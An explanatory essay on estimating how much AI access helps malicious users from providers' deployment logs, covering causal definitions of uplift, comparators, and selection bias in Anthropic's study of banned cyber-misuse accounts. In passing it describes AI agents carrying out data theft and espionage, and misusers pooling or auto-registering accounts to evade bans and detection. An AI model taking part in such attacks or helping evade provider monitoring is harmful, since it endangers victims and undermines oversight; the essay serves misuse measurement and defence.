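# Estimating how much AI access helps malicious users, using deployment data

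## The effect being estimated

Uplift is the difference between what malicious users achieve with a given form of access to an AI model and what they would have achieved without it. Developers and governments use the concept when deciding how widely to release a model, what safeguards to add and whom to exclude. Most attempts to measure uplift have been experiments in which researchers give a model to some volunteers and withhold it from others. Another possible source of evidence is deployment records, which are the logs, account details, safety flags, bans and investigation files that a company keeps when it serves a model over the internet. These records concern real misusers, meaning people or groups who use a model to cause harm. Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of misuse uplift from a provider's own logs. Part of the difficulty is defining the effect to be estimated.

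Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all such bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a serious case of such activity, in which data thieves broke into a software company and then took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The share of the work that AI did doesn't show how much of that harm would have happened anyway. Anthropic notes that thieves of this sort were active before AI, and without Claude the group might have hired help, used another model, taken data from fewer customers, or given up.

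The same problem arises in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law covers the risk that a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out that definition. A model that carried out every step of an attack contributed to it in the ordinary sense, but it provided no uplift if the attackers could have done just as much damage with something else.

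### Potential outcomes

For a given misuser and a fixed period, say a year, let Y(1) be the harm they cause if they have access to the model, and Y(0) the harm they cause if they have only the comparator. The comparator is whatever they would use instead, such as web search, an older model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. The effect of access on the harm this person causes is Y(1) − Y(0), and the share of the harm that would have happened anyway is Y(0) divided by Y(1).

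The person lives through the year only once, so if they had access, an investigator can at best learn Y(1), and Y(0) remains a counterfactual. Even a provider that recorded every keystroke and traced every stolen dollar could not observe Y(0).

Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects, because one group of people can sometimes stand in for another. The average effect over all misusers is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over the group. A provider reviewing its banned accounts wants the average over only the misusers who had access. The two averages differ when the people who take up a model gain more or less from it than the people who don't would.

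### Confounding and identification

Comparing misusers who have access with misusers who do not can give a wrong estimate of the effect. Suppose there are 100 skilled misusers and 100 unskilled ones. A skilled misuser causes $50,000 of harm a year without the model and $60,000 with it, while an unskilled one causes $5,000 without it and $8,000 with it. Eighty of the skilled misusers use the model, but only twenty of the unskilled ones do.

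The hundred users then cause $49,600 of harm each on average, and the hundred non-users $14,000. The gap is $35,600. But the model added only $10,000 to the harm of each skilled user and $3,000 to that of each unskilled user, which averages $8,600 among those who used it. (Over all 200 misusers the average effect would be $6,500.) The remaining $27,000 of the gap is there because the users are mostly skilled and would have caused more harm anyway. In general:

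observed gap = average effect on those with access + difference in Y(0) between the two groups

Skill is a confounder in this example because it influences both access and harm, which distorts the comparison. If the most capable misusers instead avoided commercial models for fear of detection, the same comparison would understate uplift and could even make the model appear to reduce harm.

The remedy here is simply to compare skilled users with skilled non-users, and unskilled users with unskilled non-users, which recovers the $10,000 and the $3,000. This requires that the analyst know who is skilled, and that nothing else that affects harm differ between users and non-users of equal skill. Showing that the data determine the causal effect under stated assumptions like these is called identification. Collecting more data does not solve an identification problem. With ten million accounts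 instead of 200, the naive comparison would still give $35,600, with a narrower margin of error.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access at random. Skill, motive, money and any unrecorded factors then balance on average across the two groups, so the difference in Y(0) vanishes apart from chance. In observational data, access depends on people's own choices and the provider's rules, so the analyst has to argue that the groups are balanced. The main limit of misuse trials is that researchers cannot ethically let participants do the harm. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI give the example of a propaganda agency. To learn directly how the agency would use a new system, someone would have to supply it with the system, which Goldstein and Sastry treat as plainly out of bounds.

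### Whose access, which outcome, over what period

Nobody can estimate "the uplift from this model" until the people, the comparator, the outcome and the period are all specified. The comparator causes the most difficulty and is discussed separately below.

The choice of people matters because uplift probably varies a good deal between them. A developer worried about biological weapons may care about novices, while one worried about espionage may care about professional teams. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) restricts its calculation to people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An average over everyone a provider has banned for cyber misuse would mix such people with state agencies and would not be a good guide to the uplift of either group.

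The choice of outcome can change the estimate by an order of magnitude. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets its baseline for cybercrime at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that baseline. The two figures cover different territories and different costs. A 1 per cent uplift means $5 billion on the first and $166 million on the second.

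Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that almost no misuser causes harm through one in any given year, with or without AI. A study of deployment records would therefore have to measure something earlier, such as attempts or steps completed, and then argue how that relates to expected deaths.

The estimate depends on the period measured, because a model may bring harm forward without adding to it. If a group that would have carried out a single theft in month six uses AI to carry it out in month two, the whole theft counts as uplift over a three-month window, but none of it does over a year. Short windows can also understate harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example settings, annualised risk took three months to cross the danger threshold because misuse attempts take time, so someone measuring harm in the first month would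 have found little.

### Being offered access and using it

A provider controls who is allowed to use its model, but some of those people never use it, and others use it without permission. In one case Anthropic describes, an intruder ran further attacks for about three weeks using access stolen from a victim.

The effect of assignment is the effect of being offered or denied access, whether or not the person complies, while the effect of use is what the model adds for someone who works with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that use adds $10,000 to a misuser's harm over a year. A provider offers access to 100 misusers, of whom 40 take it up, and denies it to 100 similar ones, of whom 10 get in anyway. The average harm differs by $3,000 between the groups, because only 30 more people in the first group used the model. The $10,000 figure is more relevant to an investigator who knows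 that a particular misuser used the model. An executive deciding whether to tighten the rules needs the $3,000 figure, because the rules are all the company can change. That figure also includes the effect of substitution, which is when people who lose access switch to another model or tool.

Anterola and colleagues include a quantity of this second kind in their risk model. They multiply AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, since anyone can copy a downloaded model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The researchers assumed these values, and they say the evidence for the effect of release conditions is the weakest in the model. Deployment records should, in principle, help estimate this factor, because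 providers change who has access to what.

### Harm in four factors

A misuser can cause more harm by trying more often, by succeeding more often or by doing more damage at each success. There can also be more misusers. This gives a simple accounting identity:

harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure but merge the first two into one factor, the volume of attacks.

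The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that with web search alone, 1,000 actors make 2 attempts each in a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $10,000 of damage per success. Expected harm is $1,000,000. With access to a new model, 1,200 actors make 3 attempts each, succeed 6 per cent of the time and do $11,000 of damage per success. Expected harm is now $2,376,000, or 2.38 times as much. It more than doubles, although no single factor rose by more than half, because the factors multiply.

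The factor of 2.38 combines two effects. The expected harm from an actor who was already active rose from $1,000 to $1,980 a year, a factor of 1.98. The rest comes from 200 people who would not have attempted anything without the model. The original thousand actors account for $980,000 of the increase and the newcomers for $396,000. A provider estimating its model's effect on a known criminal group needs the first amount, while a government estimating the release's effect on the country needs both.

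The split assumes that newcomers are as capable as existing actors, which may well be false. People whom AI has drawn into crime are plausibly less able. Suppose each of the 200 newcomers causes $500 of expected harm a year, while each existing actor still causes $1,980. Average harm per actor is then $1,733, and an analyst who compared the averages before and after would estimate uplift at 1.73, although the effect on existing actors is still 1.98. The newcomers lower the average even though they add to total harm. This mistake is easy to make with deployment records, because a provider can see which accounts exist but not which of their owners would have been active without the model.

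For newcomers, moreover, the ratio Y(1)/Y(0) is useless. Their Y(0) is zero.

### Three published definitions

Published work puts the word "uplift" to several uses, and the definitions disagree about which of the four factors may move.

Clymer and colleagues define it inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Their uplift is the risk when a developer deploys an assistant with safeguards, minus the risk when there is no assistant at all. For each situation, risk is

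R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time misusers are prepared to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after an investment of t. The integral is therefore the average success rate over people with different amounts of patience. Only p changes between situations. (In the printed formula for the risk with no assistant, p carries the label of the unguarded assistant, which looks like a slip; the surrounding definitions call for the no-assistant curve.)

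The estimate treats safeguards as a delay. Testers try to get harmful requests past them, and the developer records how long this takes. For example, suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would make 200 useful requests over 20 days, and getting 200 requests past the safeguards adds 30 days. The novice then needs 50 days to reach the chance of success they would have had on day 20, and many people will have given up by then.

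Uplift is easily confused with the benefit of the safeguards. If risk is 10 units with no assistant, 30 with an unguarded one and 12 with a guarded one, the guarded assistant's uplift is 2 units and the safeguards prevent 18. A provider that compared its records before and after introducing a new filter would learn about the benefit of the safeguards, but would need further assumptions to estimate uplift.

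Clymer and colleagues also hold the number of attempts fixed, so their model excludes the possibility that AI access leads new people to make attempts or existing ones to try more often. Experts supply most of the inputs, and the paper calls the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model is meant to warn a developer before harm occurs. Conservative guesses may be good enough for that, but they cannot replace an estimate of harm that has already happened.

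In Murray and colleagues' cyber risk model, the number of malicious actors can change with AI use. They define volume uplift as the number of actors times attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product in a baseline with negligible AI use. Efficacy uplift is the corresponding ratio for the probability of success. They apply the method to nine attack scenarios and find that no single factor drives the increase in risk in all of them, and that attempts per actor is never the largest contributor.

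Very little of the uplift in these findings was observed, which limits how much weight they can bear. The baselines come from historical data and expert review. The estimates of how AI changes them come from judgements about what a model could do for an attacker, given its score on tests of hacking skill. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five expert characters, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values.

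In the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the two groups gave similar probabilities. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70 per cent, and the two estimates of total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than probabilities. This is a particular problem for volume uplift, which consists entirely of quantities. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, so they estimate the effect of unrestricted use rather than of any access a provider actually grants.

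*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift at the level of the person, as the performance of people working with the AI divided by the performance of people using conventional tools such as search engines. A ratio of 1 means no gain. If people score zero without the AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign of a wholly new capability. It recommends measuring uplift in controlled experiments on safe stand-in tasks, with a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human adds anything.

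This definition is the easiest of the three to observe directly, but it is also the least closely tied to harm because it leaves out how many people try and how often. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute increase in success. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a rise from 10 to 50 per cent are both a fivefold uplift, but the second adds a hundred times as many successes per attempt.

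Applied to the invented case above, in which harm rose by $1,376,000, the definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Comparator | What can change | Source of the numbers | Result in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: risk with the guarded assistant minus risk with none | No assistant | Success rate only | Expert judgement and safeguard tests | $200,000 of extra harm |
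| Murray and colleagues: volume uplift | Negligible AI use | Actors and attempts per actor | Expert and simulated-expert judgement | 1.8 |
| Murray and colleagues: efficacy uplift | Negligible AI use | Success rate | Expert and simulated-expert judgement | 1.2 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: harmful capability uplift | Conventional tools | Performance of a given person | Experiments | 1.2, if performance means success per attempt |

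If only the success rate changes, from 5 to 6 per cent, while attempts stay at 2,000 and damage stays at $10,000 per successful attempt, harm rises by $200,000, about a seventh of the total increase. Two organisations could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still report uplifts that differ about sevenfold, because one counts only the change in success rate and the other counts the total increase.

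### The choice of comparator

All of the figures so far are relative to a world without useful AI. A misuser who loses access to a particular model in 2026 does not land in that world. Other models remain, including ones that run on the misuser's own computer. Suppose, still inventing, that an available open-weight model is exactly halfway between web search and the new model on every factor:

| Tools available | Actors | Attempts per actor | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
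|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Open-weight model | 1,100 | 2.5 | 5.5% | $10,500 | $1,588,125 |
| New model | 1,200 | 3 | 6% | $11,000 | $2,376,000 |

The same new model has a smaller estimated effect when the baseline is the open-weight model instead of web search. It multiplies harm by 2.38 compared with web search, but by 1.50 compared with the open-weight model, and the increase in harm falls from $1,376,000 to about $788,000. For an actor who would be active in either case, the factor falls from 1.98 to 1.37. The baseline also affects who counts as a new misuser, because 100 of the 200 newcomers would have started anyway with the open-weight model.

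Developers' frameworks and legislation differ in what they compare AI access against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures its first biological and chemical threshold against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Anterola and colleagues compared leading developers' cyber thresholds and found that Google DeepMind's specifies a comparator, the absence of generative AI, while OpenAI's specify none. In the wording analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) confirms that the enacted law keeps an exclusion for public information. On a natural reading, a developer may cite a library book containing the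 same information, but not a rival's chatbot.

Debates about open-weight models tend to favour the other comparator. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that the risk of releasing such a model should be judged against existing alternatives, including closed models. The argument is that withholding a model would prevent almost no harm if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this argument but adds that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines. It also cautions that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm could follow, since users can modify a model after downloading it.

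A serious objection to comparing each model with the last is that total risk could grow exponentially while every release looks acceptable, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns. Five successive releases that each add 20 per cent to harm multiply it by about 2.5. Open-weight releases make this worse because nobody can recall them, so each one permanently raises the baseline for the next.

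The objection is correct about cumulative risk, but it does not show that the nearer comparator is a mistake. Anyone deciding whether to suspend an account or delay a launch needs to know what people would do with the alternatives that remain. The comparison with a world without AI is for estimating what AI as a whole has done to crime.

When a provider withdraws a model, some of its users carry on with whatever alternatives exist at the time, rather than with the tools of 2021. Even a perfectly clean natural experiment in the provider's logs would therefore estimate uplift over current alternatives, and that estimate would go out of date as the alternatives improved. Estimating uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline would require outside evidence or a model of how misusers worked then.

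### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry sort the evidence on malicious use into three stages. Plausibility covers whether a system can serve a particular malicious purpose at all, usually tested by having experts try. Performance covers how well the system serves that purpose, measured through tests, experiments and comparisons with other tools. Observed use covers whether people actually use it that way, based on monitoring by providers, outside investigations and incident databases.

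Deployment records belong to the last stage, but the question about uplift belongs to the middle one, performance, where Goldstein and Sastry place the comparison with existing tools. Their example of omitting that comparison is a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, though it had not tested whether chatbots did any better than a search engine. Follow-up studies that did make comparisons had more mixed results. A ban file also lacks this comparison. It can show that a misuser relied on a model, for what purpose and how often, but all of this is information about Y(1).

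Researchers who study observed use don't have to guess what misusers want, as they do when they design an experiment. Experimenters might spend months testing whether a model helps terrorists with chemistry, when the terrorists who actually use it, in an example from Goldstein and Sastry, want help with timing, locations and communication. The experiment would then measure uplift on the wrong outcome, and researchers could see the error in the logs. The logs have their own bias, because misusers who escape detection may differ from those who are caught. Use may also change with the next model, since people who ignored one generation of tools may take up the next.

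## What deployment records contain and which misusers they miss

A misuser appears in a published dataset only after an automated system flags the account, an investigator examines it, the provider bans it, someone writes a summary of the case, and an analyst codes the summary into categories. Some misusers drop out at each stage, and those who remain are unlikely to be typical. As an invented example, suppose detectors flag 40 per cent of the misusers on a service, investigators examine half of those, the provider bans 80 per cent of the accounts examined, and a quarter of the banned accounts left enough detail to code. The dataset then holds 4 per cent of the misusers.

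### From use to a coded case

A provider's logs typically contain what the user typed, what the model produced, and any commands the model ran as an agent, but only for that provider's own service. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used a single program to send requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Each company could see at most its own part of the operation. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google found an attack system on an exposed server. The system was connected to several leading models and to locally run models, whose activity does not appear in any provider's logs.

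Gaps in the logs are hard to interpret. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the full report on Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, and Guru and colleagues infer that misusers rely on models mainly for preparation. But some of the other misusers may have done the later work with different tools.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups that pool accounts from several providers and register new ones automatically. A ban barely disrupts them, and a single actor can look like many minor misusers. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German article on Google's November 2026 findings, underground shops route their customers' requests through pools of stolen credentials,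 so many customers can look like one very busy misuser. An analyst who treats each account as one actor may get the total number of attempts right and still be wrong about both the number of actors and the attempts per actor.

Nobody knows how many misusers the detectors miss. The missed ones may well include serious cases, because Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and volume of their requests. They stood out in how they linked the steps of an attack. Anthropic also now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive, and a person who leaves after a refusal may never do enough to prompt an investigation.

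Counts of banned accounts include people who are not misusers in the relevant sense. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, while Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 for the same months of 2025. The total also depends on how many people use Claude and how hard Anthropic looks for violations, so this increase does not show that misuse rose sixteenfold. The 2025 page lists only the usage policy as grounds for a ban, while the 2026 page adds the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Some bans are errors. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, against 398,000 appeals (about 11 per cent), and 1,700 in the second half of 2025, against 52,000 appeals (about 3 per cent). The error rate among people who never appealed is unknown.

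*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives a company figure of 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. The 832-account study covers those six months and more, but its accounts equal less than 0.06 per cent of that total. Most of the 1.45 million bans presumably had nothing to do with hacking. The number of bans for cyber misuse would be more useful, but Guru and colleagues do not give it.

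Coding cases into categories also loses information. Anthropic's analysts matched each misuser's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which has no entry yet for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. An espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used an agent in almost exactly this way. In the coded data, the operation appears as 30 techniques, the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

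The most important thing missing from deployment records is the harm itself, which usually happens on a victim's network or in a victim's bank account. Google saw propagandists ask its models for help with articles and other material, but its Threat Intelligence Group has not found the results in circulation. Perhaps nobody published them, or they appeared somewhere Google didn't look. Help Net Security describes an attacker who used AI to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, learned about the attack by investigating an organisation whose systems the attacker had taken over. Anthropic's longer case studies of September 2026 do trace victims, but only for selected operations.

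### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept only cases with enough detail to match against the catalogue. They summarised the activity in each case, extracted the attacker's methods from the summary, and coded them. This gave 13,873 observed actions, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories. The most common use was writing malware, which appeared in 560 accounts, or 67 per cent.

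They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Safety-classifier scores and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

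Claude grades the user's technical skill from the account's prompts and tool use. Interfaces that let users automate actions, such as the agentic coding tool Claude Code, receive more vulnerability points than the chat window.

Analysts of cyber risk traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they want to identify the cases that most deserve defenders' attention. Their example is a person with clear malicious intent who builds working malware with Claude, but investigators have no evidence that anyone has deployed it. Multiplication would give this case a score of zero, and analysts would miss it. With addition, the account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, totaling 60. An account with 20 points on each part would also total 60, even if its owner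 had done real damage. Guru and colleagues accept this drawback. They describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, and warn against reading them as predictions of whether an attack will succeed.

The average score was 46.8. About 33.5 per cent of the accounts scored medium or higher in the first six months of the study, and 56.1 per cent did in the second six months. Very few were in the top two tiers, high and critical. Verizon used the first eleven months of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches, and *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 misusers in that version were in those two tiers. The rise therefore came mostly from a larger share of accounts scoring medium rather than low.

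### Why the score is not an estimate of uplift

Every person in the dataset used Claude, so the study has no comparison group, and one may be hard to find anywhere. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat team, assumes that all threat actors are using AI and thinks their operations have benefited (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). An analyst could compare heavy users of Claude with light users, but the two groups may differ in skill and intent.

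Guru and colleagues use the word "uplift" in discussing their results. They conclude, for example, that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a misuser gets, because its correlation with the rest of the risk score is only 0.28. This treats a high score as if it were a large Y(1) − Y(0). But an expert who could have written all the code unaided might score 90 with no uplift, while a novice whose small fraud would have been impossible without Claude might score 30. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, is more careful. It describes the rise in scores as "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous, which is fair, though the rise is also consistent with several other explanations.

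Verizon's analysis comes closer to providing a comparator. For each technique misusers asked Claude to help with, Verizon counted the known pieces of malware that already used it. According to Munera, the median technique had 55 existing examples, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one or none. So Claude was mostly helping people with established methods, which is good evidence that it wasn't giving them entirely new kinds of attack. The counts don't show whether these people could have carried out the old attacks without help, or carried out as many in a year.

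### Better detection as an explanation for the rise

The increase from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent is too large to be due to chance. If the accounts were split evenly between the two half-years, the standard error of the 22.6-percentage-point difference would be about 3.4 points. Detection selection, the distortion that arises because the data include only misusers whom someone noticed and investigated, is a more serious concern. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase", but they don't estimate by how much.

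The amount of detection change needed to explain the whole rise is easy to calculate using odds, the number of riskier accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones:

observed odds = true odds × (chance that a riskier misuser enters the dataset ÷ chance that a low-risk one does)

A share of 33.5 per cent means odds of 0.335/0.665, or 0.50. A share of 56.1 per cent means odds of 0.561/0.439, or 1.28, so the observed odds rose about 2.5-fold. If the relative chance of entering the dataset also rose 2.5-fold, the true odds did not change.

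Suppose the service has 1,000 riskier misusers and 2,000 low-risk ones in each half-year. In the first half-year, 10 per cent of each group enter the dataset, giving 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so the riskier share is 33 per cent. In the second, detection of the riskier group improves to 25 per cent, so the dataset has 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, and the riskier share rises to 56 per cent. The share would also be 56 per cent if detection of riskier misusers stayed at 10 per cent and investigators, short of time, recorded only 4 per cent of the low-risk ones.

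Modest changes at several stages could together produce a roughly 2.5-fold change in one year. To enter the dataset, an account has to pass at least four stages: a flag, an investigation, a ban, and the test of sufficient detail. If riskier accounts became 25 per cent more likely to pass each stage, relative to low-risk ones, their overall relative chance of inclusion would rise by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. The scoring may also have drifted, because Anthropic's safety classifiers both help to find accounts and feed into the impact score. A more sensitive classifier could bring more serious cases into the dataset and give the same behaviour a higher score.

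Guru and colleagues also report that misusers' requests changed between the two half-years. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose 8.9 per cent and requests for automated data theft rose 6.2 per cent, while requests for help developing attack tools fell 12 per cent and requests for help with phishing fell 8.6 per cent. They take this as a sign that misusers were moving into live operations. It may be, but the evidence comes from the same selected accounts. High-scoring accounts are used for more of this work inside networks, so detecting them better would make such work look more common. The claim that the number of misusers is growing has the same problem, since better detection alone can raise the count of detected accounts.

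Anthropic could test the explanation by running its spring 2025 detectors on logs from early 2026, investigating whatever they flag under the earlier period's rules, and scoring the accounts from both periods with the same procedure. If the rise still appeared, it would be much better evidence that misusers had changed. The test requires that Anthropic has kept the old detectors and enough of the logs, and that misusers had not learned to avoid those detectors by early 2026. It will matter more for later data, because Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. A repeat of the study would therefore probably find a larger share of high scores even if misusers had not changed.

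### How Google finds its cases

Google publishes less than Anthropic about how it selects cases. Anthropic discloses the number of accounts, the period and one criterion for inclusion. Google's May 2026 report draws on Mandiant's incident investigations, activity on Gemini, and the threat team's own research, but Google Threat Intelligence Group gives no total for the accounts it investigated or disabled and no rule for choosing which cases to describe. In an earlier report, from January 2025, Google traced activity on Gemini to more than ten Iranian hacking groups, twenty Chinese ones and nine North Korean ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*. Without a denominator, these counts don't show what fraction of each country's hackers used Gemini.

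Google's approach has the advantage of finding cases that no provider could find in its own logs. In May, Google described a criminal group with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The style of the code convinced Google that the group had used an AI model to develop the exploit, but Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The attack system that Kumari describes was discovered because its operator had left a server exposed, a mistake that more careful operators presumably avoid.

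A collection of this kind includes some people who were noticed because of how they used a model and others who were noticed because of their attacks. Mixing the two can distort a comparison even when every case file is accurate.

### Selection on a common effect

Suppose an analyst combines a provider's flagged accounts with cases from incident investigators, and wants to know whether heavy use of the model goes with more harm. Both heavy use and serious harm make a misuser more likely to enter the records:

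```
heavy use of the model  →  entry into the records  ←  serious harm
```

In statistics, a collider is a variable that two other variables affect. Here, the collider is whether a misuser appears in the records. When an analyst looks only at misusers who do, the collider's two causes can be correlated even if neither affects the other. The resulting error is called collider bias.

In an invented example, 1,600 people misuse a model, half of them heavy users and half light users. Use has no effect on harm, and half of each group cause serious harm. The provider flags 50 per cent of heavy users and 10 per cent of light ones. Separately, incident investigators trace 50 per cent of those who cause serious harm and none of the others. Misusers enter the records if they are flagged or traced.

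| Group | Misusers | Chance of entering | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, serious harm | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Heavy use, no serious harm | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Light use, serious harm | 400 | 55% | 220 |
| Light use, no serious harm | 400 | 10% | 40 |

Light users rarely draw attention unless they cause harm, so most of the harmless ones are missing from the records. As a result, 85 per cent of the light users in the records caused serious harm, compared with 60 per cent of the heavy users. This makes it look as if the model makes misusers less dangerous.

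The bias depends on how heavy use and serious harm combine to affect a misuser's chance of entering the records. If the four chances in the table were 60, 20, 30 and 10 per cent, serious harm would triple that chance whether use was heavy or light. Both groups in the records would then show serious harm in 75 per cent of cases. That figure is too high, but an analyst comparing the groups would correctly find no difference. An analyst with only the records cannot tell which pattern produced them.

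The weak correlation between skill and risk in Anthropic's data could have a similar origin. If investigators noticed some accounts because the user was evidently skilled and others because the attack was serious, the correlation among the 832 accounts would be lower than among misusers generally. If skilled people mostly escape notice unless they attempt something very serious, it would be higher. I expect both happen to some extent, and the published data don't show which effect is stronger.

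### Estimating what is missing

Several standard methods can correct for users and activity missing from the records, but an analyst who used them all successfully would still have to estimate what malicious users would have achieved without AI access.

The most direct way to estimate how many misusers the detectors miss is to audit a random sample of the accounts they did not flag. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and flags 10,000, of which investigators confirm 6,000 as misusers. Reviewers then examine a random 20,000 of the unflagged accounts, as thoroughly as they would flagged ones, and find 4 misusers. At that rate, the 9.99 million unflagged accounts would include about 2,000 misusers, which implies that the flags caught about 75 per cent of all misusers. Because this estimate rests on only 4 accounts, the 95 per cent interval for missed misusers is wide, from about 540 to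 5,100, and the share caught could be anywhere from 54 to 92 per cent. Even if the reviewers had found no misusers, the audit would be consistent with up to about 1,500 missed ones.

Reviewers can make the audit more efficient by oversampling accounts that the detectors nearly flagged, as long as they correct for the oversampling afterwards. The method assumes that reviewers can recognise misuse in the logs, which is doubtful when someone used the service only for the innocent-looking parts of an operation. It is also expensive and intrudes on the privacy of thousands of ordinary users, but an outsider has few other ways to learn how often something happens. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) study how failures of automated systems lead to harm, and they face the same lack of denominators in databases of AI incidents. They think the most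 direct solution is to partner with the companies that run the systems to get access to internal audit data.

An audit can also supply detection probabilities for a second method, weighting, which counts each recorded misuser as one divided by their estimated chance of entering the records. In the earlier illustration, the second half-year's dataset had 250 riskier accounts, each with a 25 per cent chance of entering, and 200 low-risk accounts, each with a 10 per cent chance. Weighting recovers the original totals of 1,000 and 2,000, and the apparent rise disappears. A provider could estimate the probabilities by having its own testers imitate different kinds of misuser and recording how often the detectors flag them.

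Weighting works only if misusers with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of detection, and if that chance is never zero. A type of misuser who always escapes has no recorded members to weight. Where detection is rare, small errors in the estimated chance of detection also change the results greatly. If a misuser's chance is put at 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, that person counts as 100 people instead of 50. Testers may be a poor guide to these chances, since they know less about evading a provider than people who do it professionally.

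Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what fraction of a second catch has marks. If a provider's list has 200 misusers, a police list has 150, and 30 people are on both, the estimated total is

N = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The provider found 30 of the 150 misusers known to the police, or 20 per cent, so the 200 it found in total are probably about 20 per cent of all misusers. This holds only if both lists cover the same population over the same period, analysts can match people across them, and being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other.

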